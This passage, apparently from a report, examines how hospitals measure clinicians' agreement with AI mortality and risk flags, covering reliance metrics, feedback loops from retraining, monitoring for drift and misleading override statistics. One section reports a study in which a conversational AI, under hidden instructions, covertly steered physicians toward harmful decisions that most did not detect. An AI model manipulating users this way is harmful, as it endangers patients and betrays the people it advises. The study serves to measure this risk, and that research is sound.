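Judging by their actions, doctors at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea distinguished more sharply between flagged patients at higher and lower risk. Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, followed 830 ward patients whose cardiac arrest risk scores had passed the alert threshold. For 489 of them, doctors intervened actively, which meant moving the patient to intensive care, consulting a specialist or formally deciding to forgo life-sustaining treatment. They kept the other 341 under observation. Hospital mortality was 34.8%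 with active intervention and 9.7% with observation according to the paper's abstract, but 38.2% and 1.8% according to its main text.

If active intervention counts as accepting the flag, the abstract's figures imply an AUC of about 0.66 and the main text's figures imply about 0.75. Both are well above BJC's, even though every patient had a flag. Jang and colleagues argue that clinical judgement appears to have outperformed the alert because doctors could see frailty and dementia, which the algorithm did not use. That is plausible, but the measure favours the doctors because their decisions partly caused the outcomes they were being used to predict. Forgoing resuscitation and ventilation makes death more likely, and 65.5% of the patients with such a decision died.

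### Agreement between independent judgements

Agreement is better evidence that a flag is right if doctors and nurses judge the patient without seeing the flag. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, collected such judgments at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which had no warning system in use at the time. On weekdays, a research assistant asked nurses and doctors which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. The researchers compared 3,374 of these predictions, covering 960 hospital stays, with the model's.

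| Who predicted high risk | Patients who died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|
| Clinicians and model | 60% |
| Model only | 35% |
| Clinicians only | 27% |
| Neither | 4% |

Patients whom both the clinicians and the model rated high-risk fared much worse than those whom only one did. The 60% figure is imprecise because it rests on about 11 predictions in each sample drawn from the data. The second row matters just as much to a hospital that lets doctors dismiss flags, because the model was right about one in three of the patients whom it flagged and clinicians did not. Clinicians also identified patients whom the model missed. Counting patients as high-risk if either flagged them caught 49% of the events, compared with 33% for clinicians alone and 25% for the model alone.

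Clinicians and the model agreed on 92% of all predictions, mostly because both predicted low risk. When at least one predicted high risk, they agreed only 12.5% of the time. The published sensitivities and precisions suggest that clinicians had independently identified about a third of the patients the model would have flagged. This baseline agreement is much lower than doctors' answers to visible flags might suggest, though the Toronto question was more demanding than asking whether a patient is "at risk".

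### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance usually means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Overreliance was 80% for Model A, whose doctors accepted 560 of 700 wrong flags, and 65% for Model B. Underreliance was 3% for Model A, whose doctors rejected 10 of 300 right flags, and 10% for Model B.

The trouble with these definitions is that they treat every wrong acceptance as a result of the flag. A doctor who already thought a patient was dying, and then accepted a wrong flag, made the error without relying on anything. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two measures by Max Schemmer and colleagues that avoid this problem by comparing people's answers before and after the advice:

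- Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

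Suppose two hospitals use Model A and their doctors end up accepting exactly the same flags, but baseline agreement was 80% at one hospital and 40% at the other. Suppose also that no doctor switches away from an answer that already matched the flag.

| | Baseline 80% | Baseline 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dying patients first called high-risk | 250 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Survivors first called high-risk | 550 of 700 | 250 of 700 |
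| Relative AI reliance | 40 of 50 (80%) | 140 of 150 (93%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 140 of 150 (93%) | 140 of 450 (31%) |

Doctors at each hospital accepted 560 wrong flags. At the hospital with the 80% baseline, they would have called 550 of those patients high-risk without the flags, so the flags caused only 10 errors. The larger problem there is the doctors' own tendency to overestimate risk, and warning them about the model would do little to fix it. At the hospital with the 40% baseline, the flags turned 310 correct judgements into errors, so doctors there need help rejecting wrong flags.

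Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Federico Cabitza and colleagues, in a framework that Casolin and colleagues also describe, call it "beneficial over-reliance" when someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Most other researchers would call that appropriate reliance. Anyone comparing published rates of overreliance should therefore check which cases each study counted.

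All these measures also score a decision by its outcome. If a patient with a 40% risk of dying survives, accepting the flag counts as an error even though it may have been sensible. This happens often with mortality flags, because even an excellent prediction is only a probability.

### Following the model too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people's decisions with the best choices they could have made from the information they had. Their "reliance level" is the switch rate. They ask how much a person loses by switching too often or too rarely, and how much by switching in the wrong cases.

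In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 patients as high-risk, and a doctor working without it would have judged none of them high-risk. In 50 of the cases, the doctor overlooked several recent admissions, and the model is right 80% of the time. In the other 50, the record lists an old diagnosis that no longer applies, and the model is right only 30% of the time. The doctor's first answer is the opposite of the model's, so it is right 20% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. With one point for each correct answer, the expected scores are as follows.

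| Strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 45 |
| Always follow the model | 55 |
| Follow the model only in the 50 cases where it is usually right | 75 |
| Follow the model in those 50 cases and 20 of the others | 67 |
| Follow the model in 40 of those cases and 30 of the others | 57 |

The doctor in this example uses the strategy in the last row. Guo and colleagues call the better of the two "always" strategies the baseline (*R*₀, here 55) and the best possible score the benchmark (*R*, here 75). The difference of 20 points is the most that the doctor could gain by choosing case by case. The score of 67 (*R*ₘ) is the best that anyone could do while following the model 70 times, as this doctor did. The doctor's own score is *B*, or 57. The two losses are:

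Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀) = (75 − 67)/20 = 40%

Discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀) = (67 − 57)/20 = 50%

The doctor lost 40% of the possible gain by following the model 70 times instead of 50, and another 50% by choosing the wrong cases, which left only 10%. Another doctor might follow the model the ideal 50 times but choose the cases at random. That doctor would score 50, worse than someone who always followed the model. So even a hospital that knew the ideal switch rate couldn't tell from its doctors' rate alone whether they were switching well.

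Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, the AI was so much better than people that even ideal choices about when to follow it would barely have beaten always following it. Such an experiment can show how often people follow advice, but it gives them little chance to show good judgement about when to follow it. Telling people the AI's accuracy still helped more than highlighting influential words, with similar reliance loss but smaller discrimination loss.

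In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore not have addressed the main problem, but showing them where it tends to fail might have helped.

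In the last experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. When they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, they had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first brought the amount they switched to the AI's recommendations closer to the appropriate level, but it didn't help them recognise which recommendations they should switch to.

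To use this method, a hospital would need doctors' first judgements, outcomes, a decision about how serious each kind of error is, and enough similar cases to estimate when the model is usually right. If almost every patient's record is unique, the "ideal" strategy a computer finds can reflect chance patterns in past cases, which makes the benchmark too high. To address this, Guo and colleagues also grouped similar cases and calculated a more cautious benchmark, and they report that their conclusions held.

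### Doctors' opinions as a substitute for outcomes

Outcomes take time to arrive, so an audit may use expert judgement in their place. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes a Stanford audit of two models that predict death within a year, one from the record-software company Epic and one built at Stanford. Clinicians in primary care, hospital medicine and inpatient oncology answered the "surprise question", which asks whether they would be surprised if a patient died. The audit counted the patient as truly high-risk if the clinician would not have been surprised. Precision, the share of flagged patients whom clinicians also judged high-risk, was at least 76% in every setting.

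When doctors' opinions are the standard for who is high-risk, precision equals the agreement rate, because both are the share of flagged patients whom doctors consider high-risk. Clinicians couldn't see the Epic model's predictions, so the audit provides a good estimate of how often they agree with its flags without being influenced by them. In primary care, the model flagged 30 of 338 patients, and clinicians had independently judged 25 of those 30 (83%) to be at risk. In oncology, the figure was 28 of 32 (88%). If doctors were shown this model's flags and accepted 85% of them, the flags might have changed hardly any judgements.

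In an earlier group of 5,965 patients with known outcomes, the Stanford model's precision was 61%, meaning that 61% of the patients it flagged died. About 24% of the whole group died within a year, whereas clinicians in the hospital medicine audit said that, for 44% of their patients, they wouldn't be surprised if the patient died. These were different patients, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a looser definition of "high risk" makes any flag more likely to count as correct.

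The same problem affects the audit's finding that the Epic model underestimated risk. In primary care, clinicians considered 68 patients at risk, while the model's predicted probabilities added up to about 16. Lu and colleagues describe this as underprediction relative to clinicians by a factor of 4.1. But the clinicians may have overestimated the risk. They were also judging the risk of death within two years, while the model predicted death within one.

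Research on the surprise question gives good reason to doubt that clinicians' answers to it are accurate. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* pooled 56 studies and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 69%. Only 40% of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised clinicians died in the period asked about. *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care* found that 55% of clinicians' responses were inconsistent with each other, and concluded that the question in its current form was unsuitable for prognosis.

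### When doctors and models make the same errors

An imperfect standard can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on whether doctors and the model make the same mistakes. The next table shows Model A's results against three standards. The first row uses deaths. The second uses the judgements of clinicians who have the pooled accuracy from the review and whose errors are unrelated to the model's. The third uses the judgements of the staff on North.

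| Standard of truth | Apparent precision | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30% | 60% |
| Clinicians with unrelated errors | 42% | 13% |
| Staff on North | 85% | 65% |

Clinicians whose errors are unrelated to the model's wrongly label thousands of unflagged survivors as high-risk, so judging the model against them makes it seem to miss almost all high-risk patients. North's staff are far more accurate overall, but judging the model against them makes its precision look almost three times as high as it is. They wrongly call 80% of flagged survivors high-risk, but only 3% of unflagged survivors. Because they tend to misjudge the same patients as the model, comparing their judgments with its flags hides the errors that staff and model share.

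A doctor and a model are likely to make some of the same errors when they read the same record. Both may overestimate the risk if the chart still lists a cancer that later tests ruled out, or underestimate it if the patient has rarely seen a doctor. Showing the doctor the flag makes this worse, because the doctor's answer may then partly repeat the model's. The Stanford team couldn't hide its model's flag from clinicians, and one of the two oncologists who supplied the answers for inpatient oncology reported sometimes consulting it for patients with rarer cancers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the results in the model's favour.

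The audit also found that both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic or Latino men whose recorded race was "Other". The models could be at fault, or clinicians could have judged these patients differently, and only checking later deaths could show which. The team chose the surprise question because waiting a year or two for outcomes would have greatly delayed the audit, which is reasonable for a first look. The team could still check the same patients against death records later, with little extra work.

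### Flags without an outcome

Even death can be hard to establish, because patients die at home or in other hospitals. No single source was complete, so the NYU team combined its own records, purchased death data and discharges to hospice. Including hospice discharges captures deaths that the other records miss, but it complicates any comparison of accepted and rejected flags. A doctor who agrees that a patient is dying is more likely to arrange hospice care, and the flag then counts as correct because the doctor accepted it.

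During live use, Major and Aphinyanaphongs collected outcomes only for patients the model had flagged, so they could calculate precision but not sensitivity or the AUC.

The gap is more serious when an organisation learns the outcome only if it acts on the flag. A child-welfare agency that rejects a flag may never investigate the family, and so may never learn whether the child was being harmed. If this happened with Model B, the organisation would see that 720 of its 850 accepted flags were right but would not know the outcomes of the 150 it rejected, so it could only place the model's overall precision between 72% and 87%. Treating the missing outcomes as evidence that nothing was wrong would make all 150 rejections look correct, although 80 of them were mistakes.

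The organisation could learn much of this by following up a random sample of rejected flags. With 50 of the 150, it could estimate the share that were right to within about 11 percentage points. The sample has to be random because staff would otherwise tend to follow up the rejections they already doubted. Where an investigation would burden a family, someone who hasn't seen the first decision could review the existing file instead, though this replaces the outcome with another opinion.

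### Experts given wrong output

Another way to test experts' judgement is to see what they do when the system's output is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers at a child-welfare hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some miscalculated scores, which made the test possible without an experiment. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of risk, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

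The researchers could compare the displayed score with the one the tool should have shown, so they didn't need to know what later happened to each child. The result is encouraging, but it only covers miscalculated scores. These may clash with the caller's account or the family's history, which gives a worker some reason to doubt them. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, and the file may contain no sign of the error.

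Experts can do much worse when a system gives them persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians to make decisions about real, anonymised cases in their own field, neurocritical care, with help from a conversational AI. Each physician used the same AI under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. An expert panel had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

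Most physicians made at least one harmful decision when the AI was steering them towards harm, and few did when it was helping them. More experience did not clearly protect them. Most of those who made harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about the AI, and hardly anyone suspected deliberate steering. Hospital alerts probably mislead less easily, because a mortality flag doesn't come with several rounds of argument and a doctor at the bedside can examine the patient. But the physicians in this experiment had relevant expertise and full authority to decide, and their agreement was still not a reliable sign that the advice was sound.

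## How retraining and alert changes move the rate

Hospitals retrain their models on newer records, adjust thresholds and switch off flags that staff dislike. Each of these changes can affect the agreement rate even if doctors judge patients as before. They can also create a feedback loop, in which responses to a model's flags alter the data or flags that people later use to assess it.

Doctors' responses to flags can feed back into the system through outcomes, labels or the choice of alerts. Doctors who act on a flag may change whether the patient dies. Developers may use doctors' answers as labels, the "correct" answers from which the next version of the model learns. The team in charge of alerts may remove the kinds of flag that doctors reject most often.

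### When acting on a flag changes the outcome

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would die under usual care. It flags 260 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its precision is 31%. The hospital would measure this precision by running the model in silent mode, when nobody acts on the flags.

Once doctors see the flags, the recorded precision can rise or fall. If they withdraw active treatment from the 180 wrongly flagged patients and half of them die as a result, precision rises because the predictions were partly self-fulfilling. The predictions can also be partly self-defeating: precision falls if doctors instead give extra treatment that saves 40 of the 80 patients who would have died.

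| | Nobody acts | Care withdrawn | Treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who die | 80 of 260 | 170 of 260 | 40 of 260 |
| Recorded precision | 31% | 65% | 15% |
| Recorded sensitivity | 80 of 100 (80%) | 170 of 190 (89%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The model makes the same predictions in all three columns, so neither 65% nor 15% measures its original accuracy. Recorded precision is 65% when the model's errors lead to 90 deaths and 15% when it helps save 40 people. If treatment saved 40 patients and withdrawn care killed 40 others, the two effects would cancel out and recorded precision would still be 31%.

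The same thing can distort a comparison of accepted and rejected flags. Suppose doctors accept 208 of the 260 flags (80%), including 72 of the 80 correct ones, and act only on the flags they accept.

| | Deaths among accepted flags | Deaths among rejected flags |
|---|---|---|
| Acting has no effect | 72 of 208 (35%) | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| Withdrawn care kills half of those who would have lived | 140 of 208 (67%) | 8 of 52 (15%) |
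| Treatment saves half of those who would have died | 36 of 208 (17%) | 8 of 52 (15%) |

These doctors were fairly good at choosing which flags to accept, but they appear to have chosen almost at random if their treatment works, and to have excellent judgement if they withdraw care.

Whether acting on a flag makes the model look better or worse probably depends on what the flag prompts clinicians to do. A sepsis flag prompts treatment, and treatment that prevents the predicted outcome will tend to make the model look worse. A flag that prompts a goals-of-care discussion could make the model look better, because some patients will decide against intensive treatment and die sooner. That may be what they wanted, but their deaths still count as correct predictions.

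### Retraining on outcomes that the model influenced

Altered outcomes become a bigger problem when developers use them to retrain the model. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive care stays in Boston, roughly 10% of which ended in death. The simulation had five steps:

1. Train a model to predict death, and choose a threshold that gives a set false positive rate, such as 20%.
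2. Apply the model to a new batch of patients.
3. Where the model predicts death for a patient who in fact survived, change the record to "died" with a fixed probability.
4. Retrain the model with the altered records, and reset the threshold so that the false positive rate appears to be 20% again.
5. Test the new version on separate patients with unaltered records, then return to step 2.

Only false predictions of death could change a record, because Adam and colleagues reasoned that a patient who would die regardless of treatment will still die if the model wrongly predicts survival.

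The researchers called the probability in step 3 the clinician's trust. It is how often a clinician adopts the model's prediction instead of using their own judgement, so in Lee and See's terms it is reliance. No clinicians took part, and the researchers chose the values. Under "constant trust", the probability was fixed at a value between 50% and 100%. Under "conditional trust", it was 1 minus the model's latest false positive rate, so if that rate was 30%, clinicians would adopt the model's prediction in 70% of cases.

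With full trust, the false positive rate kept rising as the researchers updated the model. In a test with logistic regression, the AUC stayed stable during this rise. Retraining moved the boundary between "will die" and "will survive" towards healthier patients but kept the patients in roughly the same order of risk, which is all the AUC depends on. A threshold that would have restored the 20% rate still existed, but the simulated hospital couldn't find it because its records now listed some of the model's false alarms as deaths.

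Lower constant trust slowed the rise considerably. Conditional trust also helped when the model was XGBoost, but not when it was a random forest. The simulated clinicians based their trust on the model's false positive rate in the original training data. For the random forest, that rate fell as the threshold rose, so they trusted the model more even though it was not improving on new patients.

A hospital that watched only its agreement rate might not notice any of this. With more false alarms, the rate would stay at 100% if doctors followed every flag, but would probably fall if they used their own judgement. Suppose retraining doubles the wrong flags in the example above from 180 to 360, and doctors accept only 40% of the additional ones because those patients look healthier. They would accept 280 of 440 flags, and the agreement rate would drop from 80% to 64% although their standards had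 not changed.

The simulation also complicates the usual advice to keep models up to date. A random forest that the researchers updated every year did much better than one they never updated when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst options, because it discards the older, unaltered records that would dilute the false ones.

### Detecting the loop and removing suspect records

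Adam and colleagues propose testing for feedback by comparing the model's sensitivity before and after launch. If flags cause deaths, the model will have predicted all of those extra deaths, so its recorded sensitivity should rise. In the example with withdrawn care, it rises from 80 of 100 deaths to 170 of 190, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03).

How early the test gave a warning depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 training patients, it detected the loop after 20 to 440 new patients, before the false positive rate had noticeably risen. With 100 training patients, it took only 30 or 40, but by then the rate had risen from 5% to 25% in one case and from 20% to 46% in another.

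The test detects only increases in recorded sensitivity, so it would miss the effect of successful treatment, which lowers it. A change in the kinds of patients a hospital admits could produce a positive result, so a positive result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that there is a loop.

The researchers also tried three ways of cleaning the data before retraining. One removed every new patient whose death the model had predicted. Another removed recorded deaths at random until the death rate returned to its earlier level. The third removed the predicted deaths the model had been least confident about. Removing every predicted death worked best, and came close to an ideal method that removed only the false ones. Random removal was nearly as good, and removing the least confident predictions did worse than both.

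The most effective method has an obvious drawback, since the only new deaths left to learn from are those the model failed to predict. It also improved the AUC on these data when there was no feedback loop, so some of its success may not carry over to other hospitals.

Adam and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case analysis. In the simulation, full trust means that every patient the model wrongly predicts will die does die, which is far more extreme than anything a goals-of-care message is likely to cause. A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), describes how the process could end with a model that predicts its own earlier outputs instead of patient outcomes.

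### When the model works as intended

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, objected that earlier work on feedback assumed unrealistic neglect by doctors. They instead simulated doctors who act on correct predictions and prevent some of the deaths. The records then include patients who showed signs of danger but survived, and a model trained on these records will tend to underestimate the risk.

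In one simulation, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the records into ten equal periods, trained the model on one period, used it in the next and then retrained it. They set the threshold so the model would catch 90% of deaths. In the mildest scenario, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths the model had correctly predicted.

After one round of retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model had no influence on outcomes. Specificity was 27% instead of 44%, so the model flagged 73% of survivors instead of 56%. This is likely because a model that underestimates risk needs a lower threshold to catch the same share of deaths, which also flags more survivors.

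This effect is surprisingly large for such a small intervention, but performance varied a lot from one period to the next, and the average drop over all rounds was smaller, from 60% to 48%. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared would die of neglect. If 10% of patients died, as in the data that Adam's team used, this assumption would alter about 4 records per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the 4.5 deaths prevented, so successful treatment may not explain the whole decline.

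One model can also interfere with another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury and then trained a separate mortality model on the resulting records. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When doctors prevented half of the kidney injuries that the first model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The mortality model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%, but its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

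With several models in use at once, a prediction can also go out of date before anyone reads it. In another simulation, the kidney and mortality models ran side by side, and acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and invalidated the other's. Of about 23,000 predictions, 259 were invalidated when doctors acted on 10% of them, and 12,803 when they acted on 75%. A doctor may be right to reject a mortality flag because the patient has improved since the model calculated it, but the hospital's log will record the rejection as an ordinary disagreement.

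The team tested two remedies: giving the model data on which patients' predictions had already been acted on, and leaving those patients out of retraining. Neither fully restored performance. Both also require the hospital to know which predictions doctors acted on, and a click on "agree" doesn't show that a doctor acted. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking people affected by predictions.

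### How trust can delay the discovery of a failing model

A model's performance can also decline without any feedback, for instance because treatments change or a hospital starts admitting different patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied how doctors' responses affect the chance of noticing such a decline. Their motivating example was the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, TREWS. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, nobody can observe whether the patient would have gone into septic shock without them.

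One solution is to monitor only the patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment has changed their outcomes. Feng and colleagues developed a method that adds up the gaps between predicted and actual outcomes as these patients come in, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. It works if the recorded information explains why only some patients received extra treatment. It can also work if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

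The researchers then simulated three levels of trust. With no trust, treatment did not depend on the model's prediction. With calibrated trust, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% had a 30% chance of receiving treatment. With over-trust, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it.

Doctors' over-trust in the model substantially delayed the alarm when the model had become inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, because doctors had treated nearly all of them and few were left to monitor. Over-trust made little difference when the model had become equally inaccurate for low-risk patients, and may even have made the alarm slightly earlier.

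If doctors give extra treatment to every patient whose flag they accept, a rising agreement rate leaves the hospital with less evidence about the model. With 1,000 flags and 85% agreement, the hospital can observe what happens to 150 flagged patients without extra treatment. If agreement rises to 97%, it can observe only 30. These patients are also unusual, because a doctor had a reason to reject each flag. Feng and colleagues mention randomly withholding some recommendations, where that is ethical, as a way to get more information.

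Retraining also delayed the alarm. After a large simulated change in patients' risks, the typical alarm came 80 patients later for a continually retrained model than for a fixed one. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the simulations with retraining produced an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model. A late alarm is not a problem in that case, but the absence of an alarm can mean either that retraining has corrected the model or that the monitor has not yet detected a problem.

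The team also tested the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using past records of patients in San Francisco. When the model was fixed, the alarm went off in late 2020 and indicated a change that had begun in May, during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the model was continually retrained, there was no alarm, and its AUC improved from 0.59 to 0.63. The doctors who treated these patients had never seen the model's predictions, so this is evidence that retraining can help when the model hasn't influenced the data.

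All three teams used simulated responses or past records, so their results show that these loops can occur but not how large they are in a working hospital. The first step does happen in practice. At BJC, for example, patients whose doctors agreed with an alert were more likely to have a change in their resuscitation status. Whether such changes noticeably distort later versions of a model depends on how many deaths they bring forward or prevent, and on how the hospital retrains the model. A hospital could measure the effect by withholding some flags at random and comparing the outcomes with those for displayed flags.

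### Training the model on experts' answers

A hospital that doesn't want to wait for outcomes could retrain its model on the doctors' responses to its flags, treating "agree" as proof that a patient was high-risk. The agreement rate would probably rise, because training adjusts a model to reproduce its labels. Accuracy would improve only where the doctors were right more often than the old model.

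Suppose a model raises 1,000 flags, half for patients who look frail and half for patients who look well but have worrying test results. In both groups, 30% die. Doctors accept 90% of the flags for frail-looking patients and 40% of the others. After retraining on the doctors' decisions, the model stops flagging patients who look well and flags another 500 who look frail. Doctors accept 86% of these new flags, but only 20% of the newly flagged patients die.

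| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flags accepted | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Flagged patients who die | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

The model has become less accurate and no longer flags the patients whom doctors were most likely to overlook. But the hospital would see a large rise in agreement and might conclude that doctors had come to trust the model.

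The problem is worse if doctors answered after seeing the flag. In the earlier example of a hospital with 40% baseline agreement and an 85% agreement rate, doctors agreed because of the flag in 450 of the 850 cases they accepted. The new model would then learn more than half of the "agree" labels as if they were independent medical judgements, when they came from the old model's influence.

In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) analyse this kind of loop in general terms. One of their examples is a house price model trained on purchases that people made on its recommendation. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gap between such a model's predictions and the recorded data shrinks towards zero, and they reproduce this with artificial data. The model then seems almost perfect when its developers test it, because people's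 behaviour has moved towards its predictions.

### What experts know that outcomes leave out

Discarding experts' answers would also be a mistake, because the recorded outcome may not capture everything that matters. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Call workers have the broader task of finding children at risk, including those the agency can help without separating the family.

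In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) tried to combine both kinds of information, using 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014. The county had no risk model then, so none could have influenced the workers' decisions.

Only one worker had assessed each call, so the researchers could not directly check whether workers agreed with each other. Instead, they trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and looked for cases it could predict with at least 95% confidence. They also estimated how much each prediction depended on any single worker, to exclude cases that seemed consistent only because the same person had handled most of the similar calls. They used the workers' decision as the label for the remaining consistent cases and the recorded outcome for all others.

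The comparison covered the calls that each model ranked as most urgent. A model trained only on outcomes was good at finding children whom the authorities later removed from their homes. It was much worse than a model trained on workers' decisions at finding cases where an investigation confirmed the report or the agency offered services. The combined model was considerably better than the outcome-only model at finding those cases, and about as good at predicting removals.

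This is good evidence that consistent expert judgement can contain information that a single outcome lacks. The evidence is not completely independent, since social workers decide whether to confirm a report and may share assumptions with the call workers. The researchers were also able to check only the calls that workers chose to investigate.

Consistent expert decisions help only if they are right. In simulations with emergency patients, the combined model had an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the outcome-only model, even when the simulated experts often misjudged some groups. It still did slightly better than the outcome-only model when half of the experts rejected every woman. But when all the experts rejected every woman, the combined model learned their prejudice as if it were expertise, and its AUC fell to 0.60.

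A hospital that wants to train a model on doctors' judgements should collect them before the doctors see a flag, and continue to check the results against outcomes. It should not use a higher agreement rate as evidence that the new version is better, because it trained the model to agree with doctors.

### Removing unpopular flags

Teams that manage alerts often try to reduce the number that doctors reject. Suppose a hospital has two kinds of flag. Doctors accept 95% of the 400 flags for patients with advanced cancer, and 60% of the 600 flags for patients with abnormal blood tests. The hospital then removes 500 of the blood-test flags.

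| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer flags accepted | 380 of 400 (95%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Blood-test flags accepted | 360 of 600 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All flags accepted | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 440 of 500 (88%) |

The agreement rate rises by 14 percentage points, although no doctor has changed their mind about either kind of flag. The overall rate is an average weighted by the number of flags of each kind, and only the weights have changed.

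To separate the two effects, the hospital can apply the new acceptance rates to the old mix of flags. Here that gives 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, the same as before. The adjustment can also reveal a decline. If acceptance had fallen to 90% for cancer flags and 50% for blood-test flags, the reported rate would still have risen from 74% to 82%, but the adjusted rate would have fallen to 66%.

Raising the threshold has a similar effect. BJC's doctors disagreed more often with alerts about less severely ill patients, so a higher threshold would probably have increased their agreement rate without making anyone more trusting.

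Removing flags can still be the right decision if almost none of the 500 patients would have died, because it spares doctors hundreds of pointless interruptions. But if a fifth of them would have died, the hospital has stopped flagging 100 dying patients, and the agreement rate would be just as high. The NYU team faced this trade-off in practice, since the threshold that gave clinicians the precision they wanted caught fewer than 5% of deaths.

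### A fall in overrides without any clinicians

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new scoring framework reduced clinicians' override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, a much larger improvement. But the study used 6,689 past cases of heart and circulatory disease, and no clinician accepted or rejected any of the diagnoses.

Instead, a language model produced a diagnosis for each case and rated its own confidence and transparency, meaning how clearly it could explain its reasoning. A formula then combined the confidence rating, scaled to between 0.5 and 1; the similarity between the model's diagnosis and the one in the patient's record; and a length score, which was 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 otherwise. If the total fell below a threshold, the study counted the case as an override.

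The weights and the threshold depended on the model's rating of its own transparency. For example, a diagnosis of suitable length could have a confidence score of 0.9 and a similarity of only 0.1, the lowest value the framework allows.

| Transparency rating | Calculation | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 | 0.55 | Accepted |
| Moderate | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.67 | 0.65 | Accepted |
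| Low | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.51 | 0.70 | Overridden |

The framework can "accept" a diagnosis that barely resembles the doctors' own, as long as the AI is confident and rates its own explanation highly. A real clinician might well reject that diagnosis. A hospital also couldn't use the formula to predict how a doctor would respond to a new case, because one of the inputs is a diagnosis the doctor hasn't made yet.

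Yu and colleagues attribute the fall in overrides to repeated tuning of the thresholds and scores. This is similar to removing unpopular flags, but here the researchers changed the rule for what counted as unpopular. The figures imply about 3,600 fewer overrides, and none of that reduction came from doctors coming to trust the AI.

The study also reports an override rate of 1.7% when the AI's confidence was very high and 99.3% when it was lowest. This pattern was to be expected, since confidence carries a large weight in the formula. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the framework's decisions with those of physicians in real time. Until someone does so, the study provides evidence about a scoring rule, not about clinicians' trust.

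### What to record

A hospital can trace most of these changes if it stores some basic information with every flag.

| Record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the rate changed when developers retrained the model |
| Threshold | Whether doctors are now seeing flags for sicker or healthier patients |
| Flag type | Whether the mix of flags changed |
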